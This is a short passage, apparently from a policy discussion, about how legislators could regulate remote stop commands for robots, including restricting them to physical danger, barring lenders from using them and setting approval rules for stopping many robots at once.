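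If legislators require a remote stop, they could allow it only in cases of physical danger and forbid lenders from using it. They could also require the robot to finish supporting a person before stopping. If they limit how many robots one command can reach, they would need to specify who can approve a larger batch and how quickly.
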